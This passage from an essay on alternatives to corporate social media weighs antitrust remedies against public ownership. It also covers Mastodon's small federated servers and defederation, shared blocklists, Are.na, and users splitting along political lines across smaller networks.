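The main alternative is to leave platforms in private hands and make them compete or obey stricter rules. On the 2019 podcast, Charlie Jane Anders said that American law had long limited how many newspapers or television stations one company could own in an area, but that nothing similar applied to Facebook or Google. Cory Doctorow made a related case that June in a *Times* opinion piece written as if from the future. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *I Shouldn't Have to Publish This in The New York Times* (2019), he asks what would have happened if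 the government had resumed stopping monopolists from buying young competitors. He also suggests "an absolute legal defense" for newcomers that challenge an established monopoly.

Doctorow warns against the wrong kind of regulation in Craphound's *I Shouldn’t Have to Publish This in The New York Times* (2019). In the future he imagines, society has tried to fix the technology giants by making them liable for what their users say. The companies respond with software that deletes anything resembling misinformation, harassment or copyright infringement, and newspapers become the only place to discuss anything important. Slow media could face a similar problem. If the law required someone to check every post, a large company would probably use software instead, because people cost more.

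Newitz's principle and the case for competition support different remedies. If a public square must not be run for profit, ten competing companies would be no more acceptable than one. But a nonprofit network might need antitrust law to survive, since it would face the same large rivals as any other newcomer. Newitz was interested in both approaches, and a government could try them together.

### Mastodon and other small networks

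When Newitz left Twitter, Mastodon was the closest thing to a working alternative. It is a federated network, so no single owner controls its servers. Newitz called it "a balm after the loss of Twitter" but doubted that it would last. They compared it to "a rebound relationship" and thought that something else would come along "unless it becomes a much bigger organization". Although Newitz advocated public ownership, they were also trying Discord, TikTok, Instagram and Tumblr, all commercial services, because they had to go where other people might be.

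The Mastodon user in the MetaFilter discussion had argued in 2019 that servers were meant to be small. Several of this user's friends shared a 50-person server that cost $31 a month, or 62 cents each, not counting the owner's unpaid time. Because the members were few and already knew one another, they could deal with bad behaviour by having "a chat with anyone being problematic". Small servers like this one are an answer to the problem of how many reviewers slow media would need, because 50 people can moderate themselves without professionals.

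Posts arriving from other servers are a harder problem. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many servers cut off contact with it, which is called defederating. Some developers also stopped their apps from logging in to it. The Mastodon user said the developers' decision drew out "free speech absolutists", who argued that everyone should have a voice. After a week of blocking and defederating, the user said, these absolutists were "effectively gone". The commenter who had written about toxic waste replied that each server decides for itself, so nobody can tell whether a hateful server is isolated. If the servers organise to cut it off together, they give up some of the independence federation was meant to provide.

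Shared blocklists, the subject of *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), are a compromise between the two. A server's owner can adopt someone else's list, which saves work but gives whoever keeps the list some of the decisions. Newitz's complaints in 2022 about Nazis and poor moderation tools suggest that the happy experience of 2019 depended a good deal on which server a person joined.

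People have continued to predict that small networks will take over. Longreads (2025) summarises James O'Sullivan's Noema essay as a forecast of "a quieter, more fractured, more human web". Its examples of the new communities include Patreon memberships and Substack newsletters, where people choose to join and creators try to keep a small audience instead of chasing a large one. This is close to the curation Scalzi wanted but further from Newitz's hope for public ownership, since Patreon and Substack are private companies.

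Belshaw, in *A design philosophy that treats users as citizens*, quotes a description of a purer case, Are.na, an ad-free site founded in 2014 where people collect and connect ideas. It has no ranked feed, trending list or endless scroll, and users make every connection by hand. The same passage describes a hypothetical app that would prompt people, when they opened it, to say how they wanted to see the world. This would give users control more gently than starting with everyone blocked, because newcomers would have something to look at. Are.na shows that such a site can last for more than a decade, but it serves people with a particular hobby and does not have to host a national debate.

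World of Weird Things is scornful of the whole tradition. It argues that people have already tried small clusters, federations and public utilities, which attracted "a few thousand early adopters at best" because users would not learn a new platform for so little benefit. That figure is too low for Mastodon, since even a sceptic on MetaFilter was asking in 2019 whether it had passed two million users. The explanation for the low uptake is more persuasive, and it fits with Newitz's own doubts.

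MediaWell's *The Great Social Media Decentralization* reports that the old platforms still have the largest audiences and that breakout successes such as TikTok are rare, but that more people are leaving for smaller services, especially from X. The moves follow political lines, with some people going to Gab and Truth Social and others to Mastodon and Bluesky. People who leave may well find better company and less abuse, but they are also less likely to meet anyone with opposing politics. Newitz had complained in 2019 that social media already divided its audience into millions of separate karaoke boxes.
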